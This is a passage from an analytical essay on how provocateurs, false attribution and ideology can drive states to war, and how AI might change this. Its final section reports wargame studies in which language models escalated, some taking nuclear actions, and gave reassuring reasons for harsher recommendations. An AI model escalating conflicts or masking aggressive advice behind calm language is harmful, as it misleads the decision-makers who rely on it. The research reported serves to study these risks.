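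The provocateur acts only when A's cost lies between 0.341 and 0.44, which is about 10% of the time. Both sides are then hawkish with probability 0.6, which adds 6 percentage points to the overall chance that both are hawkish. Cases where the provocateur does nothing add 0.341 × 0.351, or 12 points. The total is 18%, up from 11%. Mutual peace now requires A's cost to be above 0.44 and B's to be above 0.351, which has a probability of 0.56 × 0.649, or 36%, down from 44%.

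### When silence does harm and provocation fails

Two-thirds of the cases in which both sides are hawkish follow no provocation. Baliga and Sjöström compare this with the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue. If a known provocateur stays quiet, A's leader is probably not one of the wavering leaders who would have kept the peace if left alone, and so is more likely to be a hawk. In the example, B's estimate of the probability that A is hawkish rises from 33% to 38%. This makes B warier, and A becomes warier in response.

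Both countries are therefore worse off whether or not a provocation comes. Even A's most hawkish leaders are worse off, because they share the provocateur's taste for aggression but would rather face a dovish opponent. The provocateur often loses too. They gain only if A's leader has a cost between 1/3 and 0.44 and so would otherwise have been dovish. In all other cases, A does what it would have done anyway, while B is more likely to be hawkish.

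A provocation is also some evidence that the leader it is meant to influence is not a committed hawk, because a committed hawk would not need to be provoked. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Hamas's attacks during the Oslo peace process signalled that the leaders of the Palestinian Authority were moderates, and they interpret militant attacks on India sponsored by Pakistani intelligence in a similar way. However, a moderate leader who expects retaliation may stop acting moderately.

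Provocation fails completely when the actions are strategic substitutes, because anything that makes B more hawkish then makes A back down, the opposite of what the provocateur wants. The provocateur would therefore always send whichever signal kept B calmest, and B would learn nothing from it. A pacifist can succeed in this setting by holding a peace rally, which makes B more aggressive and so causes A's leader to back down.

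It is often unclear which kind of game two rivals are playing. During the Cold War, Western policymakers disagreed about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union retreat or become more aggressive. Studies of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict cited by Baliga and Sjöström found that Palestinian violence increased Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. If there is a small chance that B will back down, the provocateur keeps its power and has more incentive to provoke. If that chance is large, the provocateur loses its power.

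A second provocateur, in country B, adds another source of provocation but also gives country A information. If B's provocateur stays quiet, A can infer that B's leader is not wavering. This rules out some leaders who would have turned hawkish after a provocation from A's side, so A has less to fear and its own provocateur finds it harder to push it into aggression. Baliga and Sjöström show that peace can become either more or less likely overall. With the numbers used here, it becomes less likely. The highest cost at which a provocation works falls slightly, from 0.44 to 0.427, but provocations now come from two sides, so mutual peace falls to 33% and both sides are hawkish in 21% of cases.

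### Can states refuse to react?

In 1975 the historian David Fromkin argued that terrorism can always be defeated because its success depends on the response. "You can always refuse to do what they want you to do," he wrote. If he is right, provocateurs can succeed only when governments respond as the provocateurs intend.

Baliga and Sjöström reply that one government cannot safely ignore a provocation if it expects the other to react. As Baliga told Kellogg Insight, "both sides have to ignore provocation". In the example, B's leader knows that A is about to be hawkish, so being dovish would mean a loss of 0.6.

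In the basic model, both governments would gain by agreeing to stay calm, but Baliga and Sjöström see several obstacles. An unexpected appeal for calm might come from a hawk hoping to catch the other side off guard. Hawks and doves alike want their opponent to be dovish, so the other side cannot infer a leader's intentions from the appeal. A leader who does not react may also look weak at home. Jimmy Carter lost the American presidency in 1980 partly because he handled the Iranian hostage crisis ineffectively.

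The last obstacle matters most for Fromkin's argument. The basic model always has another equilibrium, in which everybody ignores the provocateur. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, so a firm shared habit of ignoring provocations could sustain the peaceful one. But if B's leader gains enough popularity from reacting (more than d − μ, along with some technical conditions), the peaceful equilibrium disappears. Leaders can then follow Fromkin's advice only if they can withstand looking weak.

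*The Hobbesian Trap* describes limited democracies, in which leaders lose office only if they are dovish while the opponent is hawkish. Because these leaders can lose office for being dovish but need not fear their public's anger over an unnecessary war, they are more hawkish than either dictators or the leaders of full democracies. An ideological faction that can remove a leader for weakness, but not for recklessness, would presumably have the same effect.

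Without a provocateur, two leaders can sometimes calm each other by exchanging messages, provided that the gain from surprise aggression is small. Baliga and Sjöström say it is an open question whether leaders could also defeat a provocateur this way.

### How doubt about the culprit tempts other attackers

The models so far assume that everyone knows who the provocateur is. Provocateurs gain power if others can mistake their acts for a government's. In January 1965, for example, American naval patrols returned to the Tonkin Gulf to provoke a North Vietnamese attack. Baliga and Sjöström think the Vietnamese probably could not tell whether leaders in Washington had approved the mission.

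Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study how doubt about who is responsible for an attack affects deterrence, mainly in the case of cyberattacks. In their model, one country, the defender, faces several possible attackers. At most one of them has a chance to attack, and the defender then sees imperfect evidence about whether an attack took place and who was responsible. The defender can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker, or see an attack where there was none.

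The defender wants to punish the guilty and avoid punishing the innocent. If punishing a guilty party is worth y to the defender and punishing an innocent one is worth 1 less, the defender retaliates against a suspect when y is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. A potential attacker attacks if the gain outweighs the increase in its own chance of being punished.

These two rules connect otherwise unrelated attackers. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect it more after any attack and the others less. The others then face less punishment, so they attack more often too. Each can let the blame fall on the most notorious suspect. Russian military intelligence did this, according to American authorities, when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

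The same reasoning predicts whom a false-flag attacker will imitate. The best choice is an aggressive country whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence that points to such a country is especially convincing. But a country with that reputation can also use it as an excuse, by claiming that it was framed. Suspicion fell on the Chinese government after Titan Rain, a series of attacks on American computer systems in the early 2000s. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that the culprits could have been rogue Chinese civilians, or another country that had made China appear responsible.

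For these reasons, a government that concentrates on one or two enemies may invite attacks from everyone else. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, criticize an American focus on China and Russia on these grounds. They add that retaliating hard after every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party and starting a much larger conflict. Their formal model supports a more selective policy. A defender gains by committing to retaliate more than it would otherwise want to after some attacks, but may do better to retaliate less when the culprit is especially unclear.

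### When better detection makes things worse

Better evidence often strengthens deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can also identify who carried them out. But they construct other cases in which better evidence weakens deterrence.

In one such model, the defender is Iran and the possible attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia, names chosen only for illustration. In each round, Israel can attack, Saudi Arabia can attack, or nobody can, each with a probability of one in three. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure of the culprit. At first it misses a third of all attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, while half the Saudi attacks it detects look Saudi and half look Israeli. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. An attack that looks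 Israeli therefore has a 76% chance of being Israeli, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

Iran then improves its systems and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. Iran can no longer be confident about who launched an attack that looks Saudi, so it stops retaliating for those attacks, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. As a result, Saudi Arabia is behind more of the attacks that look Israeli. The probability that such an attack is Israeli falls to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel too. Israel and Saudi Arabia then both attack whenever they can. Iran's better detection has raised the share of rounds with an attack from 43% to 67%.

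Evidence that conclusively identifies an attacker can also lead to more attacks. Suppose the United States retaliates fairly often when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, even though it may be a false alarm. Investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but it appears in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, they have more doubt that North Korea was responsible, so the United States retaliates less. In the numerical example, North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

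Baliga and colleagues measure success mainly by how many attacks the defender deters. They treat the harm of punishing an innocent country as fixed and do not model how that country responds. When a third party is trying to start a war between two states, the danger comes from that response, so the omission matters for their finding that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal always improves deterrence. They acknowledge that the model leaves out some objections to using nuclear threats against cyberattacks, such as the danger of making nuclear first use seem normal.

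### Catalytic war and AI

The idea of catalytic war dates from the Cold War, when strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear exchange. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction but remains unchanged. Many experts considered the idea unworkable before Johnson revived it.

In a summary for the Modern War Institute, Johnson identifies three features of the digital age that could help a catalyst. Commanders receive more data than they can check and may take greater risks when overwhelmed. Nuclear warning and command systems are becoming more automated and interconnected, which creates more ways to interfere with them and more chances for people to trust a faulty machine. False information, including fabricated media, spreads quickly. Johnson expects these conditions to reinforce one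 another, especially when leaders have little time and assume the worst.

In what Johnson calls a double-sided catalytic attack, a third party secretly attacks two rivals and makes each believe the other was responsible. Each side then sees its own reaction as self-defence and the other's as unprovoked aggression. A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems would do little to prevent this, since it would not bind non-state groups. Johnson instead proposes better protection for nuclear systems, stronger checks before a launch, and training and monitoring to contain errors.

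One real incident that Baliga and colleagues discuss comes closer to a catalytic crisis than most of the hoaxes Johnson describes. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, the Department of Defense found intruders in its networks who seemed to be operating from Abu Dhabi. Investigators initially blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The case shows how a crisis can make a false attribution believable, but the teenagers were not trying to start a war, and the investigators found the mistake in time.

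Johnson disagrees with Baliga and Sjöström about why provocations work. In Johnson's account, leaders are confused, hurried or deceived, so exposing the deception could stop the escalation. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders understand the situation perfectly and still become more aggressive, so fact-checking would not help because they have no false beliefs to correct.

Johnson worries about the most extreme actors, those with an apocalyptic worldview, who might want both countries to fight. Baliga and Sjöström do not discuss such people, but their logic implies that they could not provoke conflict through words alone. They would want to inflame both sides whatever A's leader was like, so no one could learn anything about that leader from their provocations. Such provocateurs could succeed only if leaders would suffer politically for not reacting, or if they could make an attack look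 like the work of a state.

Baliga and colleagues' attribution model probably understates the danger from a catalyst, a third party who tries to provoke conflict between two states. The model's attackers hope to avoid punishment and do not care who else is punished, whereas a catalyst gains when the defender strikes the wrong country. A reputation for hitting back hard, which deters every attacker in the model, could therefore attract a catalyst. This is an inference, since the model does not include such an attacker.

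### What AI might change in these models

Neither formal model includes AI, so everything that follows is inference.

Baliga and Sjöström allow for a provocation that requires a sacrifice from the provocateur, such as an act of violence. In the worked example, the provocateur would accept a loss of up to 0.29 plus whatever value they place on A's aggression for its own sake. A zealot, who values it highly, would accept a large loss even without AI, so cheap AI-made content would matter most by bringing in provocateurs with weaker motives. It could also make each provocation less effective. Baliga and Sjöström note that in some situations only acts that require a sacrifice stand out from the daily noise, and large amounts of AI-made content would add to that noise.

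The provocateur's power depends on knowing whether A's leader is wavering. AI could help outsiders judge this from speeches, leaks and public opinion, or imitate insiders who already know. Suppose the provocateur in the example has only a 50% chance of knowing the leader's cost, and stays quiet otherwise. Both sides are then hawkish in 15% of cases, compared with 11% without a provocateur and 18% with a fully informed one. Both are peaceful in 40% of cases, compared with 44% without a provocateur and 36% with a fully informed one. Better knowledge makes conflict more likely in this example partly because the provocateur's silence becomes more revealing. A provocateur who lacks this knowledge may also harm their own side by inflaming B without influencing A, particularly when tension is low.

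AI could make attacks harder to attribute by helping attackers copy another group's language, code or habits, or easier to attribute by helping investigators spot the copy. It is uncertain which effect will be larger, and the balance may keep changing. If imitation gains the advantage, more states and movements could launch attacks that are blamed on the usual suspects. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, an ideological movement that used AI to launch many attacks of its own would also draw suspicion away from everyone else, including hostile governments, and so encourage them to attack more often.

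Better detection of AI-made content could backfire in the same ways as better detection of cyberattacks. A tool that found many more fabrications without identifying who made them could leave a government less sure whom to punish. If most AI systems reliably left a detectable mark in their videos, officials might reasonably trust an unmarked video more, which would help a provocateur whose system left no mark. Similarly, in the case of the North Korean code, investigators doubted a correct suspicion because a good clue was missing.

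Monitoring weapons has a similar drawback. *The Hobbesian Trap* includes a model in which a strong country might attack a weaker one out of greed if the weaker one is unarmed, or out of fear if it is armed. The weaker country does not know which motive it faces, but it can sometimes deter both kinds of attack by keeping its arsenal secret. Technology that reveals whether it is armed leaves it open to one or the other. AI that could work this out from satellite images could therefore trigger an attack that uncertainty had prevented.

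## The historical record: ideology in past wars and crises that were contained

Bargaining and provocation models explain how ideology could lead to war, but estimating how often it has requires historical evidence. Governments with opposed ideologies have often feared and attacked each other, but governments of every kind have also stopped many dangerous incidents from becoming wars.

### Wars after revolutions

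A revolution can change a state's ideology within months while its territory and neighbours stay the same, so it offers a rough test of ideology's effects. The political scientist Stephen Walt compared seven revolutions. Wars followed those in France, Russia, China and Iran but not those in Turkey, Mexico and the United States, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Road to War* (1996). Walt thinks the last three avoided war partly because their revolutionaries had less expansionist ideologies. In *Revolution and War* (1992), he classes Mexico as a near miss because the United States intervened there twice and considered a full-scale invasion in 1916.

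Walt attributes wars after revolutions mostly to misjudgement. A revolution makes a state's strength harder to measure, and it leads the new government and its neighbours to exaggerate each other's hostility. Each side also overestimates both its own vulnerability and its opponent's. A government that expects subversion to overthrow it, and expects its enemy to collapse quickly, will see war as both necessary and easy. It is usually wrong on both counts, because revolutions are harder to export or reverse than either side expects. Iraq attacked revolutionary Iran in 1980 partly because it feared subversion, and the war lasted eight years and caused about a million casualties.

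In that case the revolutionaries' neighbour struck first. *Realism and Revolution* points out that outside powers also sent forces into Libya, Yemen and Syria after the Arab uprisings of 2011. An ideology can therefore lead to war through the fear it causes abroad, even when its believers are cautious. Lenin was cautious in 1918, when he accepted a harsh peace treaty with Germany because he thought Soviet weakness left him no choice.

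With only seven cases, we cannot separate the effect of ideology from the effects of the other changes a revolution brings. In *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, Colgan and Weeks (2014) find that revolutions lead to significantly more international conflict when they end in a personalist dictatorship, in which no strong institution can constrain or punish the leader. Revolutions also tend to bring aggressive leaders to power, so ideology may still supply the motive. But the finding fits a theory about beliefs no better than it fits Jackson and Morelli's model, in which leaders start wars because they do not bear the losses themselves.

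### Ideological distance between governments

Mark Haas, another political scientist, extends the argument from new regimes to established ones. According to a 2007 review, he argues in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* that ideological distance makes leaders fear for their power at home as well as their security abroad. A king may fear a neighbouring republic because its success could inspire republicans in his own country.

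John Owen counted more than 200 cases since 1510 in which states used force to change or preserve another country's ideological principles and institutions, as Haas (2012) reports in *Review Essay on John M. Owen*. Catholic and Protestant states, monarchies, fascist and communist states, and liberal democracies all did this. In *The Ideas-Power Nexus*, Owen adds that governments acted from interest as well as conviction, because suppressing a rival ideology in a neighboring country could make them safer at home.

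These interventions cluster in three periods: 1520 to 1650, 1770 to 1850, and 1917 to the present. Owen attributes the clusters to ideological polarisation, which develops when elites in different countries disagree about the best kind of regime and when governments are vulnerable to overthrow or a major war makes regime change more likely. At other times, states with opposed ideologies have often cooperated. By this account, ideological differences do little harm until people in one country fear that the other side's ideas could win there.

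Haas describes an "ideological security dilemma" that follows from this. A government would be safer in the long run if it converted a rival to its own ideology, but trying to do so frightens the rival and raises hostility in the meantime.

Neither Haas nor Owen shows how strong ideology's effect is compared with that of military power. Haas criticises Owen for accepting that power can override ideology without saying when, and admits to having struggled with the same question. Russia before 1914 illustrates the difficulty, because ideology's influence on its decisions seems to have varied. For years the tsars resisted an alliance with republican France because they feared its subversive influence, but they eventually formed one for military reasons. Haas also suggests that a shared conservative ideology helped to keep Germany from attacking Russia in 1905, when Russia was weak after its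 war with Japan. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, Haas (2021) later argued that alliances between ideological enemies depend on how vulnerable each regime is to ideological change at home and how far apart the ideologies are.

Statistical evidence on religion is consistent with the case studies. *Religion and state entanglement and interstate armed conflict initiation, 1990–2010* found that states with an official religion were more likely to use military force first. This is a correlation over two decades, and such states may differ from others in many other ways.

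### The democratic peace

The best-known statistical finding about regimes and war is that democracies rarely, if ever, fight each other. Dean Babst pioneered this research in 1964 by checking a list of 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941. He found none between two independent countries with elected governments. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a research summary from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, reports that most later studies agree.

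The finding is evidence about ideology only if shared beliefs cause the peace between democracies. Owen thinks they do, because liberals trust states that they see as liberal and distrust the rest. He explains apparent exceptions, such as the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, as cases in which one side did not see the other as liberal. This defence is somewhat weak, because distrust is easy to find after a war has begun. Fearon argues instead that voters punish leaders who back down from public threats, so other governments take a democracy's threats seriously and settle before war begins.

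Other scholars doubt that democracy is the cause of peace between democracies. Christopher Layne examined four crises in which democracies nearly fought, including one between Britain and the United States in 1861. He found that leaders weighed power and interest, and he found little sign of a norm against fighting fellow democracies. Erik Gartzke attributes the peace to economic development and open financial markets.

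Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs of states to explain away the correlation between democracy and peace. By their measure, this correlation is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. Some researchers, however, report that the link between democracy and peace nearly vanishes once they account for how far an economy relies on contracts. Defenders of the democratic peace say those studies contain errors. Imai and Lo's test also does not identify which feature of democracy keeps the peace.

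Two studies summarised by Democracy Action Lab count against the idea that shared ideology generally brings peace. One found that similar regimes are not enough for peace, and that disputes become less likely as the level of democracy rises. China and the Soviet Union, both Communist, came close to war in 1969. The other found that democracies are no less likely than other states to start or join disputes, and that they do start conflicts with non-democracies.

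Survey experiments isolate the effect of ideology better than history can, because researchers can change one fact about a country and hold the rest constant. In the standard design, people read about a country close to building nuclear weapons and say whether they would support an attack on it. Americans and Britons were significantly less willing to attack if the description called the country a democracy. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argued in 2025 that this was because respondents assumed democracies are white. Tomz and Weeks reanalysed the evidence in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (2025) and disagreed. When people described the imaginary country in their own words, none of the hundreds of relevant entries mentioned skin colour, and respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country.

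Survey experiments also show an effect for ordinary party politics. *The Ideological Peace* (2026) reports, from four experiments in two countries, that people feel less threatened by foreign states that share their left-wing or right-wing views, and are less willing to support sanctions or force against them. An analysis of actual military disputes supports the argument. The experiments are good evidence that ideology changes what voters will tolerate, but they don't show whether a government would go to war over it, because most voters never make that decision.

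### Deaths from mass violence

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues attribute 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, about 174 million, to fanatical actors. They also judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities, all but the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo.

These figures are not enough to establish how wars between states begin. Several of the worst episodes, such as the Taiping Rebellion in China and the purges under Stalin, took place mainly inside one country. Althaus and colleagues also counted only intentional mass killing, so their figures leave out every crisis that ended peacefully. To estimate whether fanatical governments start more wars, researchers would need to know how many crises such governments went through without going to war.

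A group's share of war deaths can be much larger than its share of the wars started. Suppose fanatical governments start 10 wars out of 100, and each kills a million people, while other governments start 90 wars that kill 50,000 each. The fanatical governments then account for 69% of the deaths but 10% of the wars. If they also make up 10% of governments, they start wars at the same rate as the others, and their share of deaths is higher only because each of their wars kills more people.

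Another reason for doubt is that Althaus and colleagues classified the events themselves, with a hypothesis in mind. They say that they are not historians and remain unsure of many of their choices. They split the Second World War into three entries, which affects the count of eight in ten. They also accept that fervent nationalism partly drove the First World War and colonial racism partly drove the killing in the Congo, so a looser definition would have raised the count to ten. Their broader conclusion, that fanatics contributed to most deaths from mass violence, would probably hold if the events were reclassified. That conclusion is a good reason to fear what a fanatical government would do in a war, but it is only weak support for predicting that a war will start.

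### Sarajevo, 1914

The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is the closest a small ideological group has come to setting off a general war. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. Princip and the other conspirators wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule. They got their weapons through the Black Hand, a secret nationalist society whose leader was also the head of Serbian military intelligence. Within six weeks five of Europe's great powers were at war.

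The murder gave Austria-Hungary an occasion for war but did not force it to fight. It declared war on Serbia a month later. In that month Germany promised its support, and the Austrian official who investigated the plot reported finding no evidence that the Serbian government was involved. Austria-Hungary still sent Serbia an ultimatum ten days after his report. Its chief of staff had been urging war with Serbia for years.

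Earlier assassinations suggest that whether a killing led to war depended heavily on the politics around it. Italian anarchists killed the French president in 1894 and the Austrian empress in 1898. Both killers were foreigners with an ideological motive, as likely as Princip to inflame the public, but neither France nor Austria went to war with Italy. French and Austrian leaders did not believe that the Italian state was using anarchists to break up their countries, whereas Austrian leaders in 1914 believed something similar about Serbia.

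Rivalry between the great powers explains much of the rest. Bellin (2025), in *Comity, Rivalry, and the Real Drivers of War*, uses 1914 to warn against reducing US-China tension to ideology, and emphasises the anxiety that shifts in power cause. Fearon's account of German fears about Russia's growth fits this reading. Still, the assassination was probably more than a pretext, because it killed a man who had opposed war with Serbia, and the Balkan crises of the previous six years had ended without a general war. The actions of Princip's group may well explain why war came in the summer of 1914, but they explain much less about why a Balkan quarrel spread to Belgium.

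Confidence in a quick victory helped the First World War spread. Germany planned to defeat France rapidly and then turn on Russia. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* describes this plan as one of many cases in which leaders convinced themselves that a war would be easy, often because of new technology. Hitler sent troops deep into Russia in 1941 without winter coats. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and it expected precision weapons to make the 2003 war in Iraq easy. Vladimir Putin may have expected the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to go almost as smoothly as the seizure of Crimea had in 2014.

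The list includes democracies and dictatorships, fanatics and career officers, so overconfidence does not require an extreme ideology. Brookings warns that a partial lead in AI could encourage the same mistake. But the examples cannot show how often confidence leads to war, because they leave out leaders who were just as sure of winning and never attacked.

### The Cold War's proxy wars

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in dozens of conflicts over more than forty years, and none became a direct war between them. This suggests that small conflicts between ideological camps don't readily set off big ones. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) take this as the main objection to their own concern that small wars lead to large ones.

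Whether the record is clean depends partly on what counts as a war between major powers. American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea for more than two years, which meets most definitions. Soviet pilots also secretly fought American pilots there, and both governments kept quiet about it. Korea is therefore an example both of a local war drawing in outside powers and of two superpowers working to limit the damage.

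The fact that no proxy war became a superpower war is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose there were 40 proxy wars, each with the same independent chance of becoming one. If that chance was 2%, there would still be a 45% probability that none of them did. At 7%, the probability would be about one in twenty. The record shows that proxy wars don't usually escalate, but it doesn't rule out a risk that people would have found intolerable had they known about it.

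Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was high and that governments managed it. They cite three pieces of evidence:

- Paul Huth studied 58 cases in which great powers committed themselves to defending an ally. The commitment failed to prevent escalation by the adversary in 41.4% of them, or 24 cases.
- American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week, and staff had to assess each one before ruling it out.
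- During the Cuban missile crisis, a rushed alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base left a single crew physically able to launch nuclear missiles without authority.

This evidence shows that things often went wrong, but it is weaker on whether proxy wars nearly became superpower wars. Huth's cases reach back to the 1880s, so many predate nuclear weapons, and a failure meant that the adversary escalated against the ally, which is far short of a world war. The false alarms were faults in warning systems and would have occurred without any fighting in Angola or Vietnam. They can also support the opposite conclusion, since officers caught all 1,152 of them, whether through luck or practice.

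Proxies may even have helped keep the peace. They let a state pursue limited aims while denying involvement, which gives its rival an excuse not to respond. Kempkey and colleagues cite Russia's use of proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and note that the serious escalation came in 2022, when Russia stopped relying on them and invaded. They credit the Cold War's outcome to communication channels built over decades, hours to decide, some distance between patrons and the groups they backed, and a shared understanding of which acts risked nuclear war.

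### Incidents that states contained

A simpler explanation for why many incidents end without war is that governments rarely go to war over one unless they already want to. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised, called the attack a mistake and later paid compensation. The United States did not retaliate. President Reagan even blamed Iran, which was at war with Iraq and had not fired on the ship.

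Eleven months later an Iranian mine damaged another American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, in the same waters. Nobody died, but within four days the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms and sank several Iranian vessels. Washington was leaning towards Iraq and regarded Iran's revolutionary government as an enemy, so the less deadly incident brought the harsher response. The comparison is imperfect because Iran had laid the mine deliberately, whereas Iraq claimed its attack was an accident. Hostility made retaliation more likely, but the fighting with Iran lasted about a day and did not become a full-scale war.

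The attack on the *Stark* is therefore good evidence that a shocking number of deaths does not by itself start a war. It is little evidence of how two governments that hate each other would handle the same event, because in 1987 both governments had reasons to settle the matter with an apology.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Selection effects distort nearly all of this evidence, because provocations that led to war are more likely to be recorded and remembered than those that did not. The assassination in Sarajevo is famous because a world war followed. Few people remember the assassinations of 1894 and 1898, and some contained incidents never became public. A collection of famous provocations therefore makes provocation look more dangerous than it is.

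The Cold War record is biased in the other direction, toward conflicts that were contained. For their proxy wars, Washington and Moscow mostly chose places where neither thought its survival was at stake. Their success in containing those wars does not show what would have happened in a proxy war over Berlin. And if a crisis had ended in a large nuclear war, there might be no one left to record it.

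Huth's cases begin only after an adversary has threatened an ally, so they leave out adversaries whom the great power's protection deterred from making a threat. The true success rate of such commitments is therefore probably higher than 58.6%. The historical record offers few tests of the democratic peace because democracies were few before 1945, and many later ones were allies against the Soviet Union and so had fewer occasions to fight.

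### What carries over to AI

The history of revolutions seems the most relevant to AI-made propaganda. Walt argues that governments cannot tell whether visible sympathy for a foreign revolution is "the tip of the iceberg, or just an isolated bunch of fanatics". Exiles add to the uncertainty by misleading the governments that shelter them. Walt found that subversive movements have rarely succeeded in spreading revolution, but fear of them has still led to wars. AI can produce large amounts of visible sympathy, and so could frighten a vulnerable regime into attacking the supposed source even if the propaganda converted almost nobody.

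A machine that shortens decisions from hours to seconds would remove one of the safeguards that Kempkey and colleagues credit for the Cold War's outcome. They add that autonomous weapons in a proxy war could hit a great power's forces by mistake. But extra time does not always prevent war. In 1914, Austria had a month to decide and an honest report from its own investigator, and it still went to war.

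An apology like Iraq's is also harder to arrange when a third party is responsible. Iraq could admit to the attack, explain it and pay compensation. A government falsely accused because of a hoax can only deny the accusation, as a guilty one would, and the ideological group behind the hoax has no reason to confess.

Past wars also suggest that such a hoax would be most dangerous between long-standing rivals. Research on these rivalries, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, finds that about 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of international conflicts and wars. A fabricated video that two friendly governments might barely notice could do serious harm between two rivals.

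## Simulated crises played by language models

Researchers can have language models play an invented crisis many times and change one detail at a time, which they cannot do with a real crisis. Such simulations could show what a model would advise a leader who consulted it, and whether giving a player an ideological aim makes war more likely. Most published studies address only the advice.

### How a simulation works

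*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that later researchers have reused. One language model played all eight invented nations. Each nation had a written description of its history and goals, with some seeking to change the world order and others to preserve it. The game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, the model wrote private reasoning for each nation and then chose up to three actions for it from a menu of 27, which ranged from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. A second model summarised the consequences at the end of each day.

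Each action counted towards an escalation score. A de-escalatory step scored −2, a neutral one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. Fifteen acts of posturing score the same as one nuclear strike, so a high average can mean either constant posturing or an occasional nuclear strike.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same instructions can lead to two quiet weeks in one game and a war in another. Rivera and colleagues therefore ran ten games for each combination of five models and three opening situations: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a neutral start.

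All five models escalated at first, even from the neutral start, and none significantly de-escalated later. In the neutral games, the average escalation score was 20.9 for GPT-3.5, 9.8 for GPT-4, 4.8 for Claude 2.0 and 4.4 for Llama 2. Nuclear actions made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's choices, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. They made up 7% of the choices of the fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. For every model and opening situation, the average score was higher at the end of the two weeks than at the start, but most of the increases were not statistically significant.

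*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), an earlier simulation of the world wars, found that even a minimal trigger could lead to something like the Cold War. This fits the view that rivalry mattered more than the assassination in 1914, but it is weak support because the models had almost certainly learned from their training text how the real wars began.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. They reran the neutral game with a small model, Mistral 7B, and tried simple changes that any user could make. Reducing the randomness of the model's output almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions.

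This is reassuring about careful users but less so about ideological ones. If fewer than 50 added words can make a model much more cautious, a leader who wants support for a confrontation can probably make it more aggressive just as easily, though Elbaum and Panter did not test this.

### Models compared with people

A model's high escalation score means little unless we know how people would have played. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in the same wargame. The players advised the American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Halfway through the game, an American AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia.

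The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the newer models did not match the experts more closely. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Some of the models' choices were more restrained than the experts' and others were more escalatory. For example, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon to select targets.

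The models were also poor at simulating disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues asked each model to write a discussion among six advisers and found a "farcical harmony" among them, even after instructions to argue. An autocrat surrounded by yes-men would gain little from such a simulation, though these models are now several generations old.

A more recent comparison suggests that models and people agree less as a crisis develops. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four training exercises designed for American students, including one on Taiwan and one on Greenland and the Arctic. Six models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of decisions in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The student baseline is small, with only 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second.

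Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round, so escalation during a game is not unique to models. The models' stated reasons, however, were mostly about cooperation, stability and reducing risk. A leader who judged such advice by its tone could miss that the recommended actions were getting harsher.

### What makes a model choose war

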